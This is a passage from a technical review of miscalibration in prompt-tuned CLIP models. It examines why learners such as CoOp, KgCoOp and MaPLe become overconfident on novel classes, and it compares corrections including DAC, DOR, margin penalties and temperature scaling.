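| DePT | 30.06 | 62.18 |
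| MaPLe | 35.46 | 13.47 |
| KgCoOp | 40.80 | 12.45 |
| PromptSRC | 42.46 | 11.08 |
| CoPrompt | 41.72 | 8.39 |

CoOp's accuracy is not far above the 25% that guessing among four labels would give, so its ECE must be mostly overconfidence. Underconfidence comes only from correct predictions, and confidence can't fall below 25% with four labels, so underconfidence can account for at most 24 of the 61 points. If it accounts for none, CoOp's mean confidence is about 93%. That would be at least 33 points higher than zero-shot CLIP's, while CoOp's accuracy is 13 points lower. CoOp would also be as confident on these classes as on the base classes, where it is right 92.5% of the time.

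MaPLe's accuracy here is less than 4 points higher than CoOp's, but its ECE is 13.47%, compared with 61.28% for CoOp. MaPLe is also 9 points less accurate than zero-shot CLIP, yet its ECE is slightly lower. Ranking these models by accuracy would therefore not show that two of them misclassify most of the tissue images with high confidence.

### KgCoOp on base classes

The same calculation tests the other half of the 2025 explanation, that KgCoOp keeps confidence at its zero-shot level. KgCoOp's average base accuracy is 82.29% and its ECE is 5.82%, so its mean confidence is at least 76.5%. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy and ECE on the same classes are 69.49% and 3.58%, so its mean confidence is at most 73.1%. KgCoOp must therefore have raised mean confidence by at least 3.4 points.

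KgCoOp's penalty thus only partly holds confidence back. Accuracy rose by 12.8 points, and if all of KgCoOp's calibration error is underconfidence, confidence rose by between a quarter and five-sixths as much. That minimum rise in confidence drops to 1.8 points with the 80.73% accuracy that Yao and colleagues originally reported for KgCoOp.

StanfordCars, which Wang and colleagues use to introduce the trade-off, fits their explanation better than most datasets. Sharifdeen and colleagues report that KgCoOp raises base accuracy there from 63.6% to 72.7%, with an ECE of 10.16%. If that error is all underconfidence, mean confidence after tuning is 62.5%, which could well be what it was before. On DTD, however, they report that accuracy rises from 53.0% to 79.4% with an ECE of 8.39%, so confidence must have increased by at least 13 points. It must also have increased by at least 8 points on both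 Flowers102 and EuroSAT.

### When accuracy and calibration part ways

In the 2025 results, tuning with MaPLe hardly changes average accuracy on novel classes (74.32% to 73.89%) but raises ECE from 4.61% to 5.46%, a harm that accuracy alone would not reveal. The effect is larger on individual datasets such as DTD, where Sharifdeen and colleagues found that MaPLe lost 2.1 points of accuracy while its ECE rose from 6.86% to 12.16%. If most of that calibration error is overconfidence, tuning mainly changed the model's confidence.

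ECE can also fall when accuracy drops. In the same results, KgCoOp loses 6.4 points of accuracy on DTD's novel classes, but its ECE falls from 6.86% to 4.38%. On UCF101 it loses 3.0 points and its ECE falls from 5.52% to 2.65%. Either its confidence fell along with its accuracy, or zero-shot CLIP had been underconfident and the lost accuracy closed the gap. In the second case, calibration improves because the model gets worse, so ECE should always be read alongside accuracy.

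MaPLe on EuroSAT is harder to interpret. Sharifdeen and colleagues report that its novel accuracy rises from 63.8% to 75.9%, while its ECE rises from 9.12% to 11.68%. The table doesn't give the direction of the error, and both directions are possible:

- If MaPLe is overconfident, its mean confidence is about 87.6%. Confidence then rose by at least 14.7 points, outpacing the 12.1-point gain in accuracy.
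- If MaPLe is underconfident, its mean confidence is about 64.2%. That is within the range possible for zero-shot CLIP, so confidence may not have moved at all while accuracy improved.

The first would be a case of the overconfidence that the paper tries to correct. The second would resemble KgCoOp on base classes, and lowering confidence would make calibration worse.

The rise in ECE may not be typical either. Wang and colleagues measured 9.06% for MaPLe on EuroSAT's novel classes in 2024, about the same as for zero-shot CLIP, and reported 6.06% in their 2025 paper. Neither paper gives accuracy for each dataset, so the only available pair of accuracy and ECE is from 2026. Ahamed and colleagues also trained MaPLe with their own correction and got an ECE of 5.23% on EuroSAT at 75.86% accuracy, almost exactly the accuracy of the uncorrected model. Two models can therefore have nearly the same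 accuracy on these five classes and differ by a factor of two in calibration error.

Accuracy and calibration on novel classes can improve together, as they do with HiCroPL and MMRL. Their average novel-class accuracies over ten datasets are 77.5% and 76.9%, compared with 74.9% for zero-shot CLIP, and their expected calibration errors (ECEs) are about a point lower than CLIP's.

### What each fault means for a confidence threshold

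Suppose a user accepts every label with at least 90% confidence and sends the other images to a person. The table extends the example from the start of this section, with invented but consistent numbers for 100 novel images.

| | Zero-shot CLIP | Lost accuracy | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 62% | 74% |
| Mean confidence | 74% | 74% | 86% |
| Labels accepted | 40 | 40 | 65 |
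| Wrong labels accepted | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of accepted labels that are wrong | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| Images sent to a person | 60 | 60 | 35 |

Each tuned model accepts seven wrong labels instead of two, so a histogram of high-confidence errors, like the one Sharifdeen and colleagues use, would not distinguish the two models.

Excess confidence makes the model accept 25 extra labels that it used to leave to a person, though the labels themselves haven't changed. If the inflated confidences still rank the images in roughly the old order, a higher threshold brings back the original 40 labels and their 5% error rate. Lowering all the confidences would do the same. Finding the right threshold is difficult because it requires labelled images of novel classes.

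When the model loses accuracy, it gets 38 of the 100 labels wrong instead of 26, but the number of accepted labels stays the same, so the user can't detect the problem from their workload. A higher threshold may remove some of the errors, but only by sending more images to a person. Someone who mainly needs good labels for novel classes would do better to use zero-shot CLIP for them, or a learner that preserves its accuracy.

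The correction proposed by Wang and colleagues reduces CoOp's average ECE on novel classes from 14.58% to 6.49% and raises accuracy from 61.74% to 72.01%. The accuracy gain could account for the whole drop in ECE, even if mean confidence did not change. A method that only rescales confidence could match that ECE but would not correct any wrong predictions.

CoOp on DTD seems to have both lost accuracy and become overconfident. About a quarter of its labels above 90% confidence are wrong, so the user would need an even higher threshold, a different model, or a person to check every image.

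Underconfidence means a person has to check more images than if the model's confidence were accurate. KgCoOp is underconfident on base classes, but its accuracy and mean confidence there are both higher than zero-shot CLIP's, so a user with a fixed confidence threshold will probably still send fewer base-class images to a person than before tuning.

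## Why confidence on novel classes exceeds accuracy

A prompt learner becomes overconfident on novel classes if it widens the gaps between the logits of those classes without ranking the labels any better. Most explanations proposed since 2024 start from the text embeddings, but researchers disagree about whether tuning spreads these apart or draws them together. A good explanation should also cover the fall in accuracy on novel classes, which seems to be the larger part of the problem for CoOp.

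### From cross-entropy to sharper probabilities

Wang and colleagues gave the most detailed explanation in 2025. It is simplest for CoOp, which leaves the image embedding *v* unchanged. The gap between the logits of labels *a* and *b* is

$$L_a(x) - L_b(x) = 100 \cdot v \cdot (t_a - t_b)$$

where *t_a* and *t_b* are the tuned text embeddings and all embeddings have length 1. The explanation has four steps:

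1. Cross-entropy raises a training image's similarity to its correct label and lowers its similarity to the other base labels. The image embeddings can't move, so the text embeddings of the base labels move apart.
2. All class names share the same context vectors, so the text embeddings of the novel labels move apart too.
3. An image of a novel class therefore gets larger gaps between its logits.
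4. The softmax turns the larger gaps into higher confidence. Accuracy rises as well on base classes, but not on novel ones.

Suppose an image has cosine similarities of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25 with three novel labels. The logits are 28, 26 and 25, so the confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2} + e^{-3}} = 0.84$$

If the top logit for an image exceeds the other two by 2 and 3, the model's confidence is 0.84. If tuning makes both gaps 1.5 times as wide, confidence rises to 0.94, but the predicted label stays the same. A model that gets 84% of such images right was calibrated before tuning and is now overconfident by 10 points. On base images, widening the gaps lowers the cross-entropy loss even when the predicted label is already right.

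The first step, that tuning spreads the text embeddings apart, is the least certain. The gap between an image's similarities to two labels can widen without the labels' text embeddings moving further apart. Two text embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, but the gap in the example is only 0.02 because the difference between the embeddings is almost at right angles to the image embedding. Turning that difference about 2.6 degrees towards the image embedding would double the gap without changing the distance. The text embeddings could also move apart in a direction that doesn't affect the gap. Whether tuning spreads them therefore has to be measured.

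### Text divergence

To measure the spread, Wang and colleagues defined a divergence score. For each text embedding *z_i*, they average the distance to its *M* nearest neighbours among the other labels, and then they average over all *N* labels:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{z_j \in \mathcal{N}_M(z_i)} \mathrm{dist}(z_i, z_j), \qquad \mathrm{FD} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

(They name cosine similarity as an example of the distance. A similarity falls as embeddings move apart, so the score presumably uses something like one minus the similarity.)

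They also proved that more variable logits lead to higher confidence in a simple case. There are two labels, and their logits are independent draws from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The confidence depends only on the size of the difference between the logits:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|z_1 - z_2|}}, \qquad z_1 - z_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 2\sigma^2)$$

A larger σ makes large differences more common, so the expected confidence rises, from about 73% at σ = 1 to about 83% at σ = 2. If the logits carry no information about the correct label, accuracy stays at 50%, and the overconfidence grows from 23 to 33 percentage points.

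This result covers only part of the argument. CLIP's logits for one image all depend on the same image embedding, so they aren't independent. If both logits rise and fall together by the same amount, their variance can grow while the difference between them stays the same. In a useful model, the logits for correct and incorrect labels also have different distributions. The proof starts from the variance of the logits, so it doesn't establish that a wider spread of text embeddings increases that variance. The restriction to two labels matters less, because multiplying all the gaps between logits by a number above 1 raises the highest probability for any number of labels.

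The main evidence comes from UCF101, where Wang and colleagues increased the weight of KgCoOp's penalty from zero (plain CoOp). CoOp's divergence was well above zero-shot CLIP's on both base and novel labels. As the penalty weight increased, divergence fell back towards the zero-shot level on both, and mean confidence fell too. The wider logit gaps they found on DTD fit the third step.

This sweep is better evidence than a comparison of different learners, because only the penalty changes. But the penalty limits the spread of the labels, keeps each label near its zero-shot position and protects accuracy on novel classes. Because these effects occur together, the experiment can't show which of them matters for calibration.

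Another experiment supports extending this explanation from base to novel labels. While tuning CoOp, the same researchers kept the embeddings of randomly chosen dictionary nouns near their zero-shot positions, which cut the average ECE on novel classes from 14.58% to 7.33%. Most of the nouns had little to do with the tasks, so the context vectors seem to distort the embeddings of names in general, including many that never appear in tuning.

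Higher divergence doesn't always mean worse calibration, however. On UCF101, too, CoCoOp, MaPLe, PromptSRC and CoPrompt generally had higher divergence and confidence than zero-shot CLIP, but their ECEs on the novel classes were between 2.6% and 4.4%, compared with 5.5% for zero-shot CLIP. This makes sense if zero-shot CLIP is underconfident on those classes, because a moderate rise in confidence would then bring it closer to accuracy.

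Spread alone can't explain CoOp's lost accuracy, because widening the gaps between the labels' scores doesn't change the predictions. The text embeddings must also have moved in ways that change how the labels rank.

### Distance from the base classes

In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed a different cause, the distance between a novel label and the labels used in tuning. They measured it by applying PIECE's proximity formula to text embeddings instead of images. A novel label scores high if it is close to its nearest tuning labels.

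The idea came partly from a two-dimensional plot of embeddings on DTD. The base and novel labels lay fairly close together with zero-shot CLIP but were clearly separated after tuning with CoOp. The researchers suggested that a label far outside the region covered in tuning may no longer align well with its images, making its confidence unreliable.

They then compared individual classes on StanfordCars. For each novel label, they took the images the tuned model assigned to it and calculated the mean confidence and the signed gap between confidence and accuracy. Labels with lower proximity had higher confidence and more overconfidence. Similar plots cover eight datasets and five learners, including KgCoOp and MaPLe. This evidence is more specific than a dataset average because it shows which labels receive the excess confidence, and the signed gap shows the direction of the error.

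The individual points are noisy. StanfordCars has about 41 test images per novel class, so the accuracy for a typical label has a standard error of around 7 percentage points. The labels are also averaged in bins, which makes the trend easier to see but hides how much it varies.

Under the usual protocol, the softmax for a novel image runs over only the novel labels. If tuning moved all the novel text embeddings by the same vector *d*, every logit would change by the same amount, 100·*v*·*d*, where *v* is the image embedding, and the probabilities would stay the same. In practice this is only approximately true, because the embeddings are scaled to length 1. The gap between base and novel labels on DTD therefore can't by itself cause overconfidence.

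Distance from the base labels must affect confidence through some other factor. A label far from the base labels may also be far from the other novel labels, in which case the 2024 finding would follow from the 2025 explanation. Or its name may be unusual, so that the tuned context vectors distort it more. One could separate these possibilities by comparing novel labels that are equally far from their novel neighbours but at different distances from the base labels.

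The success of a correction based on this distance is weak support for this explanation, because any method that lowers confidence will help an overconfident model. For CoOp, the correction reduced average ECE on novel classes from 13.84% to 7.00%, but a single temperature fitted on images of the novel classes reduced it to 7.56% without using any distances.

### Margins between the top two labels

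In 2026, Sharifdeen and colleagues attributed overconfidence on novel classes to inflated margins between the top two logits. This nearly restates the problem, because the margin limits the confidence. If the highest logit is *m* above the second-highest, the confidence can't exceed 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and with two labels it equals that. Why the margins grew still needs explaining.

Their evidence on variability is more informative. They found that more variable margins went with a higher ECE on novel classes but a lower ECE on base classes. The loss that they add to the training defines an image's margin as the correct label's logit minus the highest incorrect one, so the margin is negative when the model is wrong. If their plots use the same definition, the result for novel classes has a simple explanation. Take a model with two labels that gets half the images right:

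| Margins | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half +1, half −1 | 50% | 73% | +23 |
| Half +3, half −3 | 50% | 95% | +45 |

The more variable margins raise the model's confidence in both its right and wrong answers. The same effect appears in the 2025 proof, where more variable logits raise confidence but not accuracy.

On base classes, where most predictions are right, more variable margins should lower confidence rather than raise it. If every margin is +2, the two-label model is always right and its confidence is 88%. If half the margins are +0.5 and half are +3.5, the model is still always right, but its mean confidence falls to 80%, which makes it more underconfident. Variability therefore can't explain why more variable margins go with lower calibration error on base classes. Perhaps larger margins also tend to vary more, and their size reduces the underconfidence.

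Sharifdeen and colleagues also report that enlarging the margins during tuning can worsen calibration on novel classes if no further constraint is applied. They reason that when the model's prediction is wrong, enlarging the margins widens the gap in favour of the wrong label. That can't happen directly in training, because the loss favours the correct label of each base image. The effect has to reach novel images through the shared context vectors, as in the second step of the 2025 explanation.

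Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, found that for KgCoOp and MaPLe, a higher "contrast" generally went with a lower ECE on novel classes. Their contrast is the mean similarity to the correct label minus the mean of the highest similarities to incorrect labels, which is the average margin defined above, apart from the factor of 100. The result seems at first to contradict the margin explanation of Sharifdeen and colleagues, who attribute overconfidence on novel classes to large margins.

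The two findings are compatible because contrast depends on the correct label. A confidently wrong prediction has a large gap between its top two labels but a negative contrast. With KgCoOp, contrast was negative on FGVCAircraft, where the model assigned many images to a few dominant labels and was overconfident. It was positive on Food101, where the model was underconfident. Lv and colleagues call poor discrimination between unseen classes the root cause of the miscalibration. But low contrast largely means low accuracy, so their correlation mostly confirms that calibration is worse on difficult datasets.

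### Collapse and drift

Ahamed and colleagues attribute underconfidence on base classes to the text embeddings collapsing towards one another. For novel classes, they give a second cause: the text embeddings drift away from their zero-shot positions, which inflates confidence.

The argument for collapse starts from the ratio of the probabilities of the top two labels, *j* and *k*. With τ = 100 for the logit factor and θ for the angle between their text embeddings,

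$$\Bigl| \log \frac{p_j}{p_k} \Bigr| = \tau \, \bigl| v \cdot (t_j - t_k) \bigr| \le 2\tau \sin(\theta/2)$$

The inequality holds because *v* has length 1 and the two text embeddings are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. As θ approaches zero, the two labels must get nearly equal probabilities, whatever the image shows.

The bound is correct but far too loose to explain ordinary underconfidence. A cosine similarity of 0.9 between two labels means an angle of about 26 degrees, and the bound allows a logit gap of up to 45 at that angle, far more than near-certainty requires. The bound keeps the confidence between two labels below 95% only if the angle is under 1.7 degrees. Collapse could matter for labels with almost identical embeddings, but for most labels the small gaps must have another cause.

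The same inequality limits the effect of drift. If θ is now the angle between a label's tuned and zero-shot text embeddings, tuning can change that label's logit by at most 2τ sin(θ/2). A drift of one degree can change the logit by up to 1.75, which is large compared with the gaps in the example at the start of this section.

The bound doesn't determine whether confidence rises or falls. If the runner-up's logit of 26 falls by 1.75, confidence rises from 84% to 93%, but if it rises by 1.75, confidence drops to 55%. Drift therefore doesn't necessarily cause overconfidence. Large, unrelated shifts in many labels would tend to cause it, because they make the logits more variable. They would also scramble the order of the labels. This is an advantage over spread, because drift can explain the lost accuracy as well as the excess confidence.

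The best evidence comes from Ahamed and colleagues, who trained MaPLe with two penalties, separately and together. One pushes each base label away from its nearest neighbour, and the other holds it near its zero-shot position. The table shows averages over ten datasets.

| Training of MaPLe | Base accuracy (%) | Base ECE (%) | Novel accuracy (%) | Novel ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 82.41 | 3.29 | 75.64 | 6.18 |
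| With spreading | 81.74 | 2.49 | 72.06 | 6.80 |
| With anchoring | 82.64 | 3.25 | 75.36 | 4.28 |
| With both | 82.38 | 2.80 | 76.10 | 4.08 |

Anchoring gave the clearest result, lowering ECE on novel classes by almost 2 points, to slightly below zero-shot CLIP's 4.65%, while accuracy on those classes hardly changed. The improvement must therefore come mainly from changes in confidence rather than better predictions, which supports drift as a cause of the overconfidence.

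With spreading, accuracy on novel classes fell by 3.6 points while ECE rose by only 0.6. Ahamed and colleagues say that spreading amplifies overconfidence on these classes, but the lost accuracy could account for the whole increase in ECE, even if confidence did not rise.

### Does tuning spread the labels or draw them together?

The 2025 and 2026 explanations conflict most directly on base classes. Wang and colleagues found that CoOp increased the spread of the base labels, while Ahamed and colleagues say that prompt tuning makes the base labels collapse. Studies of test-time prompt tuning add a second conflict by linking a wider spread to better calibration.

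Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adapts the prompt to one unlabelled test image at a time. It creates altered copies of the image, such as crops, and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It then adjusts the prompt to make their average prediction more certain. This rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right. In *C-TPT* (Yoon et al., 2024), TPT raised the average ECE of ViT-B/16 over 11 datasets from 4.4% to 11.6%.

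Yoon and colleagues first compared handwritten prompts. Among prompts with similar accuracy, ECE was lower when the text embeddings lay further from their common centre, with an average correlation of −0.76 for ViT-B/16 and −0.70 for ResNet-50. TPT made the text embeddings cluster. Adding a term that spreads the embeddings out lowered average ECE on ViT-B/16 to 5.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

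In *O-TPT*, Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025) instead pushed the text embeddings of every pair of labels towards a right angle, which reduced average ECE to 4.2%. They also split the images of one dataset into halves by how similar the text embeddings were after TPT. ECE was 16.0% in the more similar half and 9.5% in the other, but accuracy was also 16 points lower in the more similar half, so those images may simply have been harder.

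Fillioux, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *SoC* that forcing the labels of similar classes towards a right angle can make the model confident even when it picks the wrong class. This happened on EuroSAT, which has separate classes for annual and permanent crop land, with similar names and images. On the larger ViT-L/14, the right-angle penalty gave an ECE of 17.7% on EuroSAT, and a gentler penalty for very similar labels reduced it to 3.2%. Plain TPT was worse than both, at 25.8%.

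Fillioux and colleagues also offer a proof that less similar labels guarantee higher confidence for any image. The result is false as stated, because an image equally similar to all *K* labels gets a confidence of 1/*K*, however far apart the labels are. It would hold for an image whose embedding coincides with that of its predicted label, but CLIP's image and text embeddings are much farther apart than that. Their experiments are better evidence that moving similar labels apart can inflate confidence.

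The studies differ in what they tuned and how they measured spread:

| Study | Tuning | Measure of spread | Reported effect of more spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | handwritten prompts, TPT | distance from the centre | lower ECE |
| Sharifdeen and colleagues (2025) | handwritten prompts, TPT | similarity of all pairs | lower ECE |
| Fillioux and colleagues | TPT | similarity of the closest pair | overconfidence if similar labels move too far apart |
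| Wang and colleagues (2025) | CoOp, KgCoOp | distance to nearest neighbours | higher confidence on base and novel classes |
| Ahamed and colleagues | MaPLe | similarity to nearest neighbour | lower ECE on base classes, higher on novel ones |

Tuning could increase the labels' average distance from their centre while reducing their distance to the nearest neighbour, or the reverse. Suppose four labels lie on an arc at −31, −29, 29 and 31 degrees, so that they form two tight pairs. Their average distance from the centre is 0.50, but each is only 0.03 from its nearest neighbour. Spacing them evenly along the same arc reduces the average distance from the centre to 0.35 and raises the distance to the nearest neighbour to 0.36.

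This may explain some of the disagreement with the TPT studies, but not the one over base classes, where both groups looked at nearest neighbours. The evidence for greater spread among base classes is more direct, because Wang and colleagues compared tuned embeddings with zero-shot ones. Ahamed and colleagues rely on a correlation between angles and ECE across datasets, which they describe as weak for base classes, and on the benefit of their spreading penalty. That benefit shows that more spread can help base classes, but not that tuning had reduced spread.

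TPT has the names of all the test classes during tuning, so a spreading term acts directly on the test labels. In a prompt learner, the term acts only on base labels and affects novel ones indirectly. In the MaPLe experiment, spreading lowered the ECE on base labels, which agrees with the TPT studies, but raised it on novel labels. The effect of spreading may therefore depend on whether training also controls the positions of the test labels.

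The correlation for handwritten prompts uses ECE, which does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the text embeddings of a poor prompt cluster tightly, its logit gaps may be small and its predictions underconfident. More spread would then raise confidence and reduce ECE, as the 2025 explanation predicts. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy would show whether each prompt is overconfident or underconfident.

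The improvement over TPT is harder to explain, because TPT is overconfident and extra spread should make it more so. Perhaps the added term helps by competing with the objective that rewards certainty, more than through the spread itself. *D-TPT* (2025) gives some support for this, because its method also improves calibration but changes how values are distributed within each text embedding rather than the distances between labels.

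### Changes in the image embeddings

With MaPLe and PromptSRC, the image embeddings change as well. If tuning turns the image embedding by an angle θ_v and the text embedding by θ_t, the limit on the change in a label's logit grows to

$$2\tau \bigl( \sin(\theta_t/2) + \sin(\theta_v/2) \bigr)$$

The logit gaps can therefore widen even if the text embeddings stay in place.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested this on four datasets with visual prompt tuning (VPT), which adds learned vectors to the image encoder. The table compares VPT's ECE on novel classes with their results for zero-shot CLIP and CoOp.

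| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | VPT (%) | CoOp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 4.91 | 8.20 | 19.84 |
| StanfordCars | 3.31 | 1.93 | 11.81 |
| DTD | 8.89 | 13.04 | 26.49 |
| UCF101 | 5.52 | 4.79 | 18.09 |

VPT worsened calibration on Flowers102 and DTD, so changes in the text embeddings aren't the only possible cause. CoOp's errors are much larger on all four datasets, but it also made 200 passes through the training images while VPT made only five, so the comparison doesn't show that changes to the text side are inherently more harmful.

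The success of anchoring MaPLe's text embeddings suggests that text drift contributes a good deal to its overconfidence. But MaPLe computes the image encoder's prompt vectors from the text encoder's, so a penalty on text drift may also restrain the image side. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to freeze each side in turn.

### Separating spread from drift

Most of the evidence for these explanations is correlational, and the experiments that intervene usually change spread, drift and accuracy together. Two simple manipulations of a tuned CoOp model could separate them without further training.

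One test would be to rotate all the novel text embeddings together while leaving the image embeddings fixed. This would preserve the angles between the text embeddings, and so their spread, but move each one away from its zero-shot position. If confidence rose as accuracy fell, that would show that drift can cause overconfidence without extra spread.

The second test would move the tuned text embeddings towards their common centre until their spread matched zero-shot CLIP's. If the embeddings are not then rescaled to length 1, this shrinks every logit gap by the same factor, as a higher temperature would. The predictions would not change, so any remaining overconfidence would have to come from something other than the extra spread.

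## Choosing a correction and checking that it worked

The best correction depends on whether the user can tune the model again. Without retuning, the user can adjust only the model's confidence. With retuning, the user can also protect accuracy on novel classes or switch to a prompt learner that needs little correction.

### With a finished model

The simplest option is to go back to the handwritten prompt for novel classes, which is possible because prompt tuning leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. This is a strong option for CoOp, since zero-shot CLIP is more accurate and better calibrated than CoOp on those classes. But the user has to know which images show novel classes, and loses any accuracy that tuning gained on those classes.

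Distance-aware calibration (DAC), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the tuned prompt and needs only the names of the classes, not images. It works as follows:

1. Compute the text embedding of every base and novel label twice, once with the handwritten prompt and once with the tuned one, and scale each to length 1.
2. For each novel label, average the distances to its five nearest base labels. Call this average *d* before tuning and *d′* after it.
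3. Turn both averages into proximities and divide them to get the label's factor:

$$\gamma = \frac{e^{-d'}}{e^{-d}} = e^{-(d' - d)}$$

4. For each image, find the predicted label, multiply all of the image's logits by that label's factor, and apply the softmax again. Base labels have a factor of 1.

Suppose tuning raises a novel label's average distance from 0.6 to 0.9. Its factor is then e^(−0.3) = 0.74. In the previous section's example, tuning widened an image's logit gaps from 2 and 3 to 3 and 4.5, which raised the confidence from 0.84 to 0.94. DAC shrinks the gaps to about 2.2 and 3.3:

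$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.2} + e^{-3.3}} = 0.87$$

The prediction stays the same because every logit shrinks by the same factor. In this case DAC removes most of the excess confidence, but a full correction would need a factor of 0.67. The formula does not tie the change in distance to the change in the logit gaps, so DAC can correct too little or too much. If tuning moves a label closer to the base labels, the factor is above 1 and DAC raises the confidence.

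DAC lowered the average ECE on novel classes for all seven learners in the 2024 paper. ECE fell most for CoOp (13.84% to 7.00%), CoCoOp (6.29% to 4.82%) and MaPLe (5.77% to 4.61%). It hardly changed for KgCoOp (4.36% to 4.32%), presumably because KgCoOp's penalty had already kept the labels near their original positions.

The result on DTD is encouraging for someone who accepts only confident labels. Among CoOp's predictions with over 90% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy went from +18.6 points to −0.9, but between 60% and 70% confidence it was still +24.1 points. On FGVCAircraft, CoOp's ECE was 17.38% after DAC.

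Because the factor depends on the predicted label, DAC can also run on a joint list of base and novel class names, but it would leave some wrong predictions overconfident. If the model mistakes a foxglove, a novel class, for the base class "rose" with 94% confidence, the factor is 1 and the confidence stays at 94%.

Ordinary temperature scaling can't calibrate both base and novel classes well with one temperature. Fitting the temperature on base classes leaves CoOp's average ECE on novel classes at 12.95%, and fitting it on novel classes raises the ECE on base classes from 2.95% to 13.05%.

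A user who knows which images show novel classes could use a separate temperature for them. Fitting it requires labelled images of classes not used in tuning. ImageNet can supply these, since nearly all its classes are new to a model tuned on, say, flowers. When Wang and colleagues fitted a temperature on ImageNet in 2025, CoOp's average ECE fell from 14.58% to 7.96% on novel classes but rose from 3.07% to 8.25% on base ones. They count the rise against the method, but a user can avoid it by applying the temperature only to novel classes.

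### If the model can be retrained

Switching to a different tuning method may help more than correcting the current one. Across ten datasets, Ahamed and colleagues report an ECE of 3.72% and an accuracy of 76.9% on novel classes for MMRL without any correction, compared with 4.75% and 72.7% for CoOp with their correction.

Users who want to keep their learner can add dynamic outlier regularization (DOR), a penalty in the tuning loss that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. KgCoOp's penalty holds the base labels near their zero-shot positions, which tends to cause underconfidence on base classes. DOR holds other words in place instead, so the base labels are free to move.

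The words come from WordNet, a database of more than 150,000 English words. DOR removes the base class names, ranks the remaining nouns by their average similarity to the base classes, and keeps the top 5,000. For FGVCAircraft these include "airliner" and "jetliner". At each update it draws a random batch of *B* nouns and adds their average drift to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda \Bigl( 1 - \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \cos\bigl(\psi(t'_b), \psi(t_b)\bigr) \Bigr)$$

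Here *t′_b* is the noun in the tuned prompt and *t_b* is the same noun in the handwritten one. The weight λ is 8 for CoOp and 2 for other learners. The penalty also stabilizes the novel class names because they share the same context vectors.

The choice of nouns matters little. In a separate comparison, CoOp's ECE on novel classes was 7.09% with the most similar nouns, 7.33% with random ones and 7.72% with the least similar. The real names of the novel classes worked much better, giving an ECE of 4.34% on novel classes and 3.13% on base classes. The researchers treat that result as an upper limit on performance, because the names are normally unknown during tuning. But a shop that already has next year's product list could use those names without any photos of the products.

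Accidental overlap between the nouns and the novel classes doesn't explain DOR's success. Removing all novel class names from the pool raised CoOp's ECE only from 6.49% to 6.77%.

Sharifdeen and colleagues proposed a pair of penalties in 2026. The first acts on the margin *m* between the correct label's logit and the highest incorrect one. It rewards a large average margin and penalises variation between images:

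$$\mathcal{L}_{margin} = -\alpha \cdot \overline{m} + \beta \cdot \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

The second penalty, called moment matching, keeps the mean and covariance of the base labels' text embeddings close to their zero-shot values. This is looser than KgCoOp's penalty, since two labels could swap embeddings without changing either quantity. Moment matching seems to account for most of the improvement on novel classes. For MaPLe over ten datasets, the individual results with the margin penalty alone average 6.15%, the same as without any penalty. The paper gives this average as 5.09%, which doesn't match its entries. With both penalties, the average is 4.48%.

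The angular-margin method of Ahamed and colleagues combines the spreading and anchoring penalties from the previous section's MaPLe experiment. With θ as the angle between a label's tuned and zero-shot embeddings, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + 0.4 \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j} \max_{k \neq j} \cos(t_j, t_k) + 1.4 \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

When the angle θ between two embeddings of length 1 is small, θ² is almost exactly the squared distance between them. The anchoring penalty, which accounted for most of MaPLe's improvement on novel classes, is therefore close to KgCoOp's, but with a weight of 1.4 instead of 8.

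### Comparing the gains

The table gives CoOp's average results on novel classes before and after each correction. The last column assumes that all of the ECE is overconfidence, both before and after.

| Correction | Datasets | ECE before (%) | ECE after (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Implied change in mean confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC (2024) | 11 | 13.84 | 7.00 | 0 | −6.8 |
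| DOR (2025) | 11 | 14.58 | 6.49 | +10.3 | +2.2 |
| Margin and moment (2026) | 11 | 12.45 | 4.79 | +1.0 | −6.7 |
| Angular margin (2026) | 10 | 12.63 | 4.75 | +3.4 | −4.5 |

These rows can't be used to rank the corrections, because the uncorrected CoOp runs differ and the last row leaves out ImageNet. The 2026 papers don't provide a fair comparison with DAC either. Ahamed and colleagues also seem to have reused the old DAC results for CoOp, since their 7.13% is exactly the 2024 paper's average without ImageNet.

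The two 2026 corrections are easier to compare because both papers use the same uncorrected CoOp results. Over the same ten datasets, CoOp's ECE is 5.06% with the margin and moment penalties and 4.75% with the angular ones. This 0.31-point difference could be due to chance or to minor differences in settings. By comparison, CoOp's ECE with DOR fell by 1.75 points, from 6.49% to 4.74%, when Wang and colleagues selected DOR's nouns by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity.

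The 2025 paper does allow a direct comparison between DOR and the temperature fitted on ImageNet. The table shows average ECE on novel classes.

| Learner | Uncorrected (%) | ImageNet temperature (%) | DOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 14.58 | 7.96 | 6.49 |
| CoCoOp | 6.14 | 4.81 | 4.02 |
| MaPLe | 5.46 | 4.05 | 4.44 |
| KgCoOp | 4.48 | 3.36 | 3.99 |
| PromptSRC | 4.15 | 3.48 | 3.80 |

The temperature does better than DOR for three of the five learners, without any retraining. Its averages may be slightly too favorable because ImageNet is also one of the 11 test datasets. Still, the temperature alone may be enough for someone who only wants better confidence on novel classes.

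### Better predictions or lower confidence

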